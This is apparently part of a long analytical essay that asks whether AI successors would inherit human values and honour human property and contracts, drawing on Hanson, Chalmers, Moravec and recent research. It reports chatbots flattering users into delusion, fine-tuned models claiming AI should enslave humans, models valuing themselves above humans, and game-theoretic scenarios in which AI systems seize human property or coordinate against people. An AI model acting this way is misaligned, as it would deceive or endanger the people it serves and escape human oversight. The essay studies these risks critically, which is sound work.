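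### Shaping values with feedback

Training on human feedback looks more like ordinary upbringing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever in the network produced the answers they liked. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that owners would teach household robots by saying "good!" and "bad!", as trainers teach circus animals. He thought this would gradually shape a robot's likes and dislikes as well as its skills.

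People who judge a model's answers can't see why it gave them. A model that cared about honesty and one that cared about approval could give the same honest answer and receive the same reward. Parents face this problem too, since a child may share her toys only because somebody is watching. But parents live with the child for years and often see her when she has forgotten they are there. Children also inherit social drives that tend to turn a wish for approval into lasting values. Parents have these advantages, yet Hanson, in his 2012 reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, says they have had only "modest success" in imprinting their values on their children.

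Feedback and other later training can also teach much more than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they gave finished models further training, using a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but their answers in conversations unrelated to code also included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

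Parents would not expect a teenager who learned to cut corners at work to start supporting the enslavement of humanity. The model may have generalised this way because it had learned from human writing which traits tend to go together. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users resembles a villain, and villains often hold other harmful views. If so, the model's bad behaviour would lend Hanson some support, because it would rely on a very human idea of character. It would also mean that developers could change a model's whole character by accident.

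Later work has found the same effect in more realistic training. Stories about good AI didn't protect a model against it, though Tice and colleagues had hoped they would. The best defences so far come late in training. In one, developers tell the model openly that the bad behaviour is part of the task, so that it doesn't come to treat the behaviour as normal. This resembles the security class example.

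Models may also revert to their early training. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 research by Ji and others, which found that language models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining. Grown children may also return to what they learned early, but they still have human drives, while a model has only what it learned from the web.

### Selling to human customers

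Hanson argues mainly from the market, where he expects firms to want AI systems that fit into human roles. In 1994, Moravec similarly expected that only companies whose robots could interest human customers would earn enough to survive, so human tastes would steer the evolution of robots.

But as Carlsmith objected, fitting in doesn't require human values. An undertaker who feels nothing can comfort a family as well as one who grieves with them. Customers pay for the behaviour they see. They have little reason to care what values produced it, and usually can't find out.

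Dog breeding is perhaps a better example for Hanson. People have selected dogs for work and company over thousands of years, and many dogs seem truly attached to their owners. Selection for usefulness can evidently produce something like affection. But breeders started with wolves, which already lived in families and cared about one another, so the breeders had an existing capacity for attachment to select for.

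Heylighen thinks that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, but he worries that a system people choose because it pleases them will also tend to flatter them. He mentions cases in which chatbots went along with users' delusions until the users became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves. A decent parent sometimes refuses to give a child what she wants, and the child can't switch to another parent. But a firm whose product refuses too often may lose the customer. The market therefore selects more strongly for some human qualities, such as charm, than for others, such as the willingness to give unwelcome advice.

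Market pressure also works only while there is a market. Moravec imagined that some robot companies would lose their parent firms and have to fend for themselves in space, far from customers and taxes. People would already have written human law into the companies' software, which he thought would make them very trustworthy. But in space they would seldom meet the situations those laws covered, and the laws would matter less and less as the companies redesigned themselves. The scenario is fanciful, but it illustrates the weakness of Hanson's argument quite well, because human upbringing is supposed to keep working after the child has left home.

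### What current models seem to prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models have picked up from training. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these descriptions and made them choose the state they would prefer from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

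They then tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome a utility, a number that stands for how much the model wants it. Since the same model may answer differently on different occasions, the utility isn't fixed but follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

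Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models were more decisive, and their choices fitted a single ranking better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI.

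The study found disturbing cases in which models valued themselves above humans or were opposed to particular individuals. If these results reflect real values, they are awkward for Hanson. Hardly anyone whose writing went into the training text would put a chatbot's existence above a human life, so the models didn't simply inherit that preference from the people who made them.

The basic finding has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. The researchers fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94 percent of the time on average and at least 89 percent for every model and topic, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

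The meaning of the rankings is much less clear. The same paper also used them in experiments on behaviour and reports that an outcome may fail to work as an incentive even when a model's answers favour it. When people claim to value something highly but do nothing to get it, others usually doubt the claim. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries also shifted with the context in which it was deployed. People's basic loyalties mostly stay the same from one setting to another, even when their tone changes.

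Consistency is also weaker evidence of values than it sounds, because a skilled novelist could answer hundreds of questions consistently on behalf of a fictional character. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, meaning what models say they would choose. Their results make it hard to claim that models only repeat opinions at random, but don't show that a model would give anything up to get what it ranks highest.

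### Acquired preferences and real values

Heylighen would not be surprised by the gap between what models say and what they do, because he thinks AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. If a data centre loses power, the AI stops, and nothing in it tries to get the power back. The AI has learned which answers people prefer, but nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it.

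He supports this by arguing that real decisions involve too many interacting considerations for any possible computer to work out a complete utility for every outcome. Living things manage because evolution gave them many partial checks, such as taste, pain, fear and social norms, which guide them without adding up to one number. On this view, the paperclip maximizer could not exist in the real world. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found don't refute him, since putting 500 sentences in order is far easier than judging every consequence of a plan. But his argument doesn't rule out an AI that does great damage by pursuing one goal. Humans can't calculate complete utilities either, and many have done enormous damage in pursuit of one rough idea.

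The distinction between acquired and inherent values also creates a problem for Heylighen's own view. He defines values as systematic preferences, so models that choose consistently have values, though they have no body that depends on them. But most of the values that generations quarrel about are acquired in humans too. Nobody is born with a belief in democracy or a horror of divorce, yet people have died for both. Heylighen could answer that humans hold acquired values firmly because they have attached them to inherent ones, such as loyalty to the people who taught them. That is plausible, and his claim would then be about how firmly AI systems hold their values, which researchers can test.

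Hanson expects digital minds to hold real values, and he expects those values to change. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that minds made in the human image would get their main norms from their culture, as people do, and that their culture could drift. He considers what would make the drift better or worse:

- Selection would be much stronger. Firms could make new digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to bare subsistence, and cultures with harmful customs would fail as peasant villages once did.
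- Variety could go either way. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the move from humans to machines differently.
- The tendency to drift would be about the same as in humans, if digital minds inherited the usual human mixture of reluctance to change things and admiration for people who change them.

He worries that humans will prevent this by keeping digital minds under tight control. The digital minds would then have no culture of their own and would drift along with human culture.

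This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, in which he reassured readers that AI systems would pass laughter, friendship and liberty on to the systems they built. Strong selection at subsistence wages would preserve only traits that helped digital minds survive, or at least hardly hindered them. Poor peasants did sing and fall in love, so some of these traits might last. But peasants couldn't easily edit out their love of music to save time, as digital minds might.

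In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson nevertheless hopes that capitalism will give AI systems more adaptive cultures. A reader objected that he was using "adaptive" in several senses: a culture can be good at spreading, an AI system can be good at making money for its owner, and a way of life can help humans survive. The reader pointed out that rich capitalist countries are already good at making money but have very few children. If AI cultures got better at spreading and making money, that would not guarantee human survival.

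If Heylighen is right, AI systems will reflect whatever their users want, so there is no independent AI culture to worry about. AI would then be less like a successor and more like a very good tool that human generations hand down to one another. The comparison with children is interesting only to the extent that Hanson is right and AI systems hold values of their own.

### Copying a mind and editing it

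A child inherits a shuffled half of each parent's genes and has to learn everything else from the beginning. In *Mind Children*, Moravec laments that so much of what a person has worked to learn dies with them. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, with all its knowledge and preferences, which is a far more reliable way to preserve values than any human parent has had.

If a developer's mistake gives a model a nasty preference, every exact copy will have that preference along with the model's good ones. Human siblings turn out differently even in the same home, so a mistake by their parents seldom harms all of them in the same way.

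Copying also doesn't ensure that values pass from one generation of AI to the next, because developers want each model to be better than the last. A reader of *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* pointed out that AI systems would face this problem too. If it is hard to give a more capable mind the right values, a superhuman AI should hesitate to build its own successor, because an improved version, unlike an exact copy, might not share its values.

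New models often learn from text that older models have produced, and they may pick up traits that the text never mentions. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats too, though its fine-tuning data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open Qwen model. Another team has since found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

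Human parents unintentionally pass on traits such as an accent or a fear of dogs, but other people can notice these. Children don't become fond of cats from hearing a parent read out a list of numbers. If harmful traits can pass to an AI system through text that has no visible connection to them, developers could check every line of the training text for anything objectionable and still pass on a trait they didn't want.

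The effect may be narrower than it first seemed. Cloud and colleagues didn't see it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it seems to require closely related models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check this in the GPT models. If the paper is right, a successor might not inherit traits this way when developers train it by the usual method of updating all its weights.

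Developers can also change a model's values directly, without years of persuasion. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who deliberate about policy. They report that its political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a single feature inside one of the company's Claude models, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Moravec expected people to use such powers freely. He thought enslaving a human took force and indoctrination, but engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. He also imagined a person leaving Earth as a bolder version of himself while a copy, altered to prefer staying, remained behind.

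AI systems could inherit their makers' values more faithfully than any child does, because developers can edit them directly. Parents can do little more than talk to a grown child who has become callous, but a developer who notices the same change in a model can try to correct it and then test thousands of copies to see whether the correction worked.

It could also make inheritance much less faithful, because a model's values are so easy to change. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit of their stories about good AI by adding them only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training. They were also able to make a model worse that late in training. The benefit survived some further training unrelated to values, which suggests that it isn't completely fragile. But training intended to remove it would presumably be more likely to succeed, and anyone can download the weights of an open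 model and try.

However carefully developers train a model, its values will still depend on everyone who can later change them. A child who grows up kind may meet bad company, but it influences her slowly and she can leave, whereas a model can't get away from whoever holds its weights. Parents depend on nobody having that kind of power over their children. Human generations have never had to live with it, so this is a difference in kind, though developers could reduce it by guarding the weights.

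Moravec thought that minds free to redesign themselves would protect their own values. They would keep changing the details of their design but would rarely touch a sort of constitution of basic principles. He argued that former humans would mostly stay decent, because nobody decent would choose to become a psychopath and because a long-lived mind would benefit from a good reputation. The first reason also implies that a mind that began as a psychopath would stay one if it saw no reason to become decent.

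## The gap in power and Chalmers' reply to Hanson

Hanson expects the kinds of arrangements that protect the old from the young to restrain AI successors too, even successors that don't share human values. Selfish adult children seldom endanger their elderly mother, because they have jobs and neighbours, a court might punish them, and they expect to be old one day. Her pension comes from strangers who feel nothing for her. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers doubts that such arrangements would restrain AI+ systems, which could have a far greater advantage over humans than the young have ever had over the old.

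### Ninety IQ points in 300 years

Hanson had argued that existing trends, including the Flynn effect (a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade), would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answers that Hanson ignores how long this would take. At that rate, the average IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, to 190. IQ scores only compare people with one another, so nobody can say exactly what an average of 190 would mean, but Chalmers thinks it would reach AI+ at best, an increase far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. He allows that economic and cultural growth may be more powerful. But by Hanson's own account, the last increase of that size took 100,000 years, and Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument that the next would take only a few centuries.

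This is a little unfair, since Hanson did point to earlier jumps in the growth rate. He hardly needs another jump on his preferred measure, the capacity of a whole civilisation. His doubling times imply about one doubling in 100,000 years of foraging, five under farming and seven in the last century, with perhaps a few more in early industry. If growth continued at the present rate of one doubling every 15 years, there would be 20 in the next 300 years, more than enough for another change as large as that of the last 100,000 years.

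So Chalmers has the better argument about individual minds, and Hanson has the better one about civilisations. But conflict depends on how much more capable the strong are than the weak people they live alongside. If IQ scores rise by three points a decade, people born 30 years after their parents would score about nine points higher on average, and families have coped with a gap of that size.

### Payment and law

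Chalmers finds two problems with Hanson's plan to protect humans through contracts. Humans may be able to offer AI+ systems less than those systems could gain by doing something else. AI+ systems may also have little incentive to respect human law.

The two problems would arise at different times. Someone who saves for retirement hands over money while they are still earning and gets it back when they are weak. Humans could do the same while AI systems still needed human money, land or work. But by the time the AI systems had to pay out, they would already have what humans had given them, and only the law would stop them from keeping it all. If human police could no longer enforce a judgement against them, the systems would have to want to obey it, or other powerful systems would have to make them.

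Both problems depend on what AI systems want, and Chalmers thinks even human-like values might not be enough. He mentions what happened when human societies invaded indigenous ones. The blogger guive reviews some of these encounters in *The case for AI property rights* and finds that invaders often left the inhabitants with considerable property. The British didn't confiscate all property in India, for example, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The worst case guive knows of is Tasmania, where the technological gap was extreme. Europeans killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

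The Cherokee are a harder case for Hanson because they had done roughly what he recommends, making treaties with the United States government and adopting its preferred farming methods. President Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. guive blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the decision hurt Americans too, since other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars got worse. He may well be right, but the prospect of that harm didn't protect the Cherokee.

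### Neighbouring generations

In *When Is “Soon”?*, a blog post replying to Chalmers, Hanson accuses him of quietly assuming a sudden jump. In this scenario, which Hanson and Yudkowsky call "foom", one harmless-looking machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, and its values change unpredictably along the way. Hanson concedes that familiar ways of managing conflict seem insufficient in that case, but he denies that rapid growth in general creates the same problem.

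Generations far apart have always differed enormously in power, and later ones have had little incentive to respect the wishes of distant ancestors. Hanson thinks people managed their conflicts mainly because overlapping generations had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values.

In Hanson's first thought experiment, people's descendants gradually become more capable, live faster and leave shorter gaps between generations. The next 300 years then bring as much change as the last 100,000. He asks why these descendants couldn't manage their conflicts as their ancestors did, since similar events would just happen closer together.

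They probably could if everyone sped up, but humans with ordinary bodies and brains would not speed up. 100,000 years contain about 3,300 generations of 30 years each. Fitting them into 300 years would leave about 33 days for each. A human who lived to 80 would live through nearly 900 of these generations and see as much change as would once have taken 27,000 years. Every fast generation would still have neighbours of comparable power, but the human would have had them only near the start.

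Hanson anticipates that someone will object to so many generations overlapping, and offers a second thought experiment. Suppose the industrial revolution never happened, so the economy still doubles only once every thousand years, but people have learned to preserve brains in plastic and revive them. A tiny fraction of each generation is preserved this way and revived at some point over the next thousand generations. Hanson asks whether this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, and make it crucial that no future generation ever had the wrong values.

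A few bewildered guests would hardly disturb society as a whole, since each ordinary generation would still deal mainly with the generations just before and after it. But the guests would depend almost entirely on their hosts. If AI left unenhanced humans behind, they would all be in the guests' position.

The guests would at least be cheap to support. Over a thousand generations of 30 years, the economy would double 30 times, so the last guests would wake to one about a billion times larger than the one they left. A millionth of its income would be a thousand times the total income of the old economy. Generosity can therefore cost the powerful almost nothing, but they still need some reason to be generous.

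Chalmers's 2010 article only partly supports the charge that he assumes a sudden jump. He describes a "speed explosion", in which computer designers that themselves run on computers double their speed every two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it. But he treats this as separate from the intelligence explosion, and his main argument doesn't need it. That argument allows decades for each step beyond human-level AI, though he says "within years" would not be unreasonable and mentions that some people would say days for the last step.

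Chalmers' worry about power would apply even if AI++ came decades after AI+, rather than emerging from a small project over a weekend. If AI+ arrived when someone was 40 and AI++ when they were 70, they would spend their old age among superintelligent beings.

Hanson ends his post with a sensible rule that whether something happens "soon" depends on how fast other things happen. He says he might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster than expected if other processes, such as the search for cures, went a hundred times faster. For humans facing AI successors, one relevant comparison is the length of a human life, which isn't speeding up. By Hanson's rule, growth that seems gradual to AI systems could be sudden for the people living beside them.

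His comparison relies on neighbouring generations having comparable power. Humans living among successors hundreds of generations ahead of them would have no generation close to them in power, so their situation would differ in kind from old age. Those who enhanced themselves enough to keep up could avoid this situation.

### Why the strong keep promises to the weak

Comparable power can't be the whole explanation for peace between generations, because many very old people are helpless and still receive their pensions. Economists have another explanation, which doesn't depend on kindness. In 1975 Peter Hammond analysed a game in which an endless line of players each decide once whether to support the player before them. Offerman, Potters and Verbon tested the game with 77 people at Tilburg University (*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, 1998). Each player's payoff, in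 Dutch guilders, depended on their own choice and the next player's.

| A player's choice | Next player supports them | Next player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Support the previous player | 50 | 15 |
| Refuse | 70 | 30 |

A player who thinks the next player will ignore their choice should refuse, since refusing gives a higher payoff in both columns. But suppose each player supports the previous one only if everybody so far has given support. Then a player gets 50 for giving support and 30 for refusing, so even selfish players have a reason to keep the pensions going.

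The same idea explains cooperation in other settings. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argues that people with limited lives cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that outlasts them. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves that almost any mutually beneficial outcome can last if players live long enough and their lives overlap for long enough. But an outcome is mutually beneficial only if each side does better than it could without the other's cooperation. An AI system that could safely take everything might not gain from any arrangement that left humans their property.

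Real players also did much worse than the theory allows. In the basic experiment, only 5 of 31 choices (16 percent) were supportive. The researchers then gave new players advice from an earlier participant, who recommended supporting the previous player as long as nobody had yet refused. This raised support to 37 percent. Even then, players who gave support earned less on average than those who refused, 36 guilders against 42.50. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long lines of players using the strategies people had written down after this advice, support fell from 37 percent at the start to 7 percent. Sixteen of the 38 people who got the advice had written that they would always refuse, and their refusals set off the punishments that the advice called for.

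Actual pension systems hold up far better, presumably because governments collect contributions by law and most workers have parents they care about, neither of which was true in the experiment. The experiment is therefore evidence against Hanson's remark that shared values mattered much less, but only mild evidence, because strangers making one choice in a laboratory are a poor model of a family or a state.

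Confidence in the future helps too. *The Assurance Problem for Transfers Between Generations* describes how the young support the old, trusting that later generations will support them in turn. Pension systems have made that future support believable largely because economies and populations kept growing.

A simple inequality can show how these considerations might apply to AI. It is only an illustration, loosely based on the work of Hammond and Cremer, and the numbers are invented. A strong party that cares only about its own interests keeps its promise to a weak one if

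o + d × p × b ≥ c + s

The letters stand for the following:

- o is what the weak party can still pay.
- d is how much the strong party values a future benefit compared with the same benefit now.
- p is the chance that others will later treat the strong party as it treats the weak one now.
- b is what that treatment would be worth to it.
- c is the cost of keeping the promise.
- s is what it could seize by breaking the promise.

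| Strong party | o | d | p | b | c | s | o + d × p × b | c + s | Keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age humans | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
| An AI that never weakens | 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| An AI that expects others to overtake it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Just |
| The same AI with more to seize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 11 | No |

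Working-age humans keep their promise even though the retired give them nothing in return, because they will be old too. They would stop if p fell below 0.8, so their good behaviour depends on trusting the next generation. Chalmers's problem, in its simplest form, is that the AI that never weakens has no old age ahead of it and so lacks the humans' reason to behave well, though it does receive a small benefit from them.

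Hanson's argument is strongest for an AI that expects others to overtake it. AI systems don't age, but newer ones may surpass them within months, so they could have more reason than a young human to care how the strong treat the weak. If an AI expected to be overtaken so soon that it valued future treatment as much as a benefit now, d would be 1, and p would need to be only 0.3. Rapid succession would therefore help humans here, although it causes them much trouble elsewhere in the comparison.

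But p may be very low, because a newer system deciding what to do with an older one might care only how the older one had treated other AI systems, not how it had treated humans. Humans avoid this difficulty because the working-age people who support the old will themselves become old people of much the same kind.

In the last row, humans own enough for the AI to seize 10. The AI would need a p of 4.2 to keep its promise, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. This is a difficulty for Hanson, because his contracts would let humans retire on large savings, which would give the AI more to seize. An AI with a great deal of its own to lose might still keep its promise, but even if it were certain that others would treat it the same way, b would have to be at least 21.

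Changes in the law could alter some of these numbers. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights that corporations already have, such as the rights to make contracts and own property. AI systems could then gain from trading with humans, which would raise o. guive supports similar rights but points out that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. If AI systems could do everything more cheaply themselves, o would shrink again.

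Salib and Goldstein also consider that humans who expected AI systems to overpower them would have a reason to destroy those systems while they still could. Parents have complete power over their children for years and know the children will one day be stronger than they are, yet very few try to keep a child helpless to prevent this. They love the child and may need its help later. The inequality leaves out such love, which could make a strong party glad to keep a promise that would otherwise be against its interests.

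### Whether AI systems would act as one bloc

The inequality also treats the strong party as a single agent. In most countries, people under 50 could easily overpower everyone over 70, but they don't join forces to do it. They work for rival firms, vote for rival parties, and in wars fight one another on behalf of countries that include their grandparents. AI systems might be just as divided. If they belonged to different companies and governments, their conflicts could have humans on every side.

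guive argues that AI systems would then protect human property for selfish reasons. If some of them robbed humans, every AI system would have to wonder whether it might be next, and people and machines would stop working and investing. He compares humans with the people of Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. His historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. The economy collapsed, and within a few years Lenin retreated from the attempt to abolish property.

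By this reasoning, even a paperclip maximizer might prefer to get a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, because a revolution would be risky. guive accepts that the argument fails in some cases. A single AI that became more powerful than everyone else would need no rules for living with equals. AI systems that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property rights to avoid conflict. They might also adopt a rule that protected only AIs' property.

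*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, predicts something like that last rule. When a farmer takes eggs from his hens, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. AI systems could likewise rob humans and remain trustworthy to one another. They might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI to look after their shared interests. Humans couldn't safely join such agreements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

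The same page describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say how the arrangement would end, but humans would surely soon be in charge. The example proves less than it seems to, because mice don't know that they own anything. Human babies don't know either, yet some own fortunes, which are managed by trustees whom courts can punish for stealing. Helplessness alone doesn't make property unsafe. But babies are protected by powerful adults who love them and were once babies themselves, and humans under the care of AI systems might have no such protectors.

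guive doubts that AI systems will coordinate as well as this. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in an AI that several had built together. Each might also conceal its real strength to get a better bargain. These are good reasons to doubt perfect coordination. But excluding humans wouldn't require perfection, as human history shows. Slaveholders in the American South protected one another's property for generations while denying their slaves the right to own any. Settlers who moved onto Cherokee land didn't start to doubt the deeds to their own farms. People can feel safe behind a rule that excludes others, so long as they are sure which side of it they are on. Alaska is a special case because a reason for robbing Alaskans would apply almost as well to people in Ohio.

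Divided AI systems could still want humans as allies. If two AI blocs each had 45 percent of the world's power and humans had the other 10 percent, humans could decide the contest. If humans had only a thousandth of 1 percent, they could decide it only when the blocs were almost exactly even. As the human share shrank, each new generation of AI systems would therefore have less reason to seek human support. Companies may also run millions of copies of a single model. The copies would be more alike than the members of any human faction, and might side with one another more easily.

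guive thinks AI systems would be more likely to rob humans if a separate and very powerful society of them suddenly met human society, as Europeans met the Tasmanians. If many kinds of AI instead developed gradually inside firms that also included humans, it would be harder to draw a line between AI systems and humans. He adds that denying AI systems any rights would make that line clear, and slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people in general.

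### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

A gradual rise would give people more time to create such mixed institutions. The pace depends partly on how much each generation of AI helps to produce the next. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Chalmers is more careful and relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

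He also passes on a parody that a teacher in Berkeley suggested to him. A superteacher, better than anyone at teaching, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, because human brains have limits. Machines may not have those limits, but better designers don't guarantee an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

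Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put this into a form that researchers can test. They measure each link in the chain by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. In their baseline model, AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or more computing power if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

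e₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of further improvement, e₂ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, and e₃ is the effect of more capable AI on the rate at which algorithms improve. Suppose they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress would gradually slow. If e₃ rose to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and progress would speed up by itself.

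Cunningham and colleagues measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a common scale. They estimate that for AI progress to accelerate without outside help, a one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent. This estimate depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising. As of September 2026, then, AI probably wasn't improving AI research enough for progress to accelerate without outside help, but it might soon.

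Other things could hold back an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, AI systems may lack the judgement to choose good ones, and data could run short. guive gives similar reasons for putting the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at only 5 to 10 percent. AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at most other work, and those broader abilities would matter most in a struggle with humans.

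These are reasons to doubt foom, and to that extent they support Hanson. But AI can change very quickly without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms, much of them the work of human researchers, cut the training time needed to match one measure of the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700. The training time halved about every nine months, which is about 1/25 of the time a person takes to grow up.

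If AI systems gained power gradually, humans would have some years alongside systems roughly as powerful as they are, and Hanson's contracts might work well between them. Later systems would inherit those contracts, but by then the humans named in them would have little to pay with and few ways to enforce them.

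## Whether the values of successors matter

One reason to care about successors' values is that humans who could not enforce their old contracts would depend on what the AI systems around them wanted. This reason lasts as long as there are humans to protect. The other is that successors' values would affect what they do with the world once humans no longer shape it. Hanson plays down both reasons. He thinks good law can protect the living whatever their successors want, and he sees no principle for deciding which changes in values would make the distant future worse.

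### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson once asked his students what kind of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, most of the experts accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post about these conversations, Hanson argues that both groups had the wrong priorities.

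Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they liked, cheap goods, a use for their skills, and protection from thieves and murderers. Few would look for a country full of short, sickly people, or consult an international survey of values. A retiree would care less about using their skills but would still want the rest. Hanson thinks people should choose robots in the same way. As long as robots are about as capable as humans, the best ones are productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees living on their savings. Robots will respect those savings because the law that protects them also keeps the peace among robots.

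A retiree can ignore the survey, however, because it covers only humans, who mostly disapprove of murder and look after the old. A foreigner can live with the differences it records, such as those over obedience or divorce. But if the people of one country didn't care whether foreigners lived or died, the retiree would want to know that.

Whether robots obey the law also depends partly on their values. A reader of the post pointed out that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Hanson could answer that robots don't need to respect the law for its own sake, as long as breaking it leaves them worse off. But that incentive shrinks as humans have less to offer, as in the promise-keeping model.

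Robots could also harm humans without breaking any law, because laws change. Hanson concedes that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the laws under which the natives prosper. In a comment on another post by Hanson, a reader imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The AI systems would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at market prices, so humans might keep all their property and still be unable to afford children.

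In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that similar values can make conflict worse. If everyone wants a house with a sea view, rich newcomers will outbid the locals, whereas newcomers who prefer mountains will leave the coast alone. He is right, but "similar values" can mean either that people each want the same thing for themselves or that they want the same outcome. Two strangers who each want the last seat in a lifeboat are rivals, but parents who both want their child to have it are allies. People who worry about AI want it to share human values in the second sense, by caring about what happens to humans.

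### What shared human nature did for the Cherokee

Chalmers concludes that Hanson's remedies will work only if the motives of AI systems fall within an "appropriate range". If AI systems are enough like humans, people may have something to offer them, and the systems may have reason to value legal stability. If they are very different, we can learn little about them from how humans respond to payment and law. Even human-like motives may not be enough, as his example of invaded indigenous societies illustrates.

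The Cherokee and the settlers who took their land had the same evolved nature, including the same capacity for sympathy. The Cherokee also had treaties, a written constitution, and an 1832 US Supreme Court ruling that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government didn't make Georgia comply, and in 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee to leave. Neither the law nor a shared nature protected them, and the shared nature may even have made things worse, since the settlers wanted the same farmland for much the same reasons.

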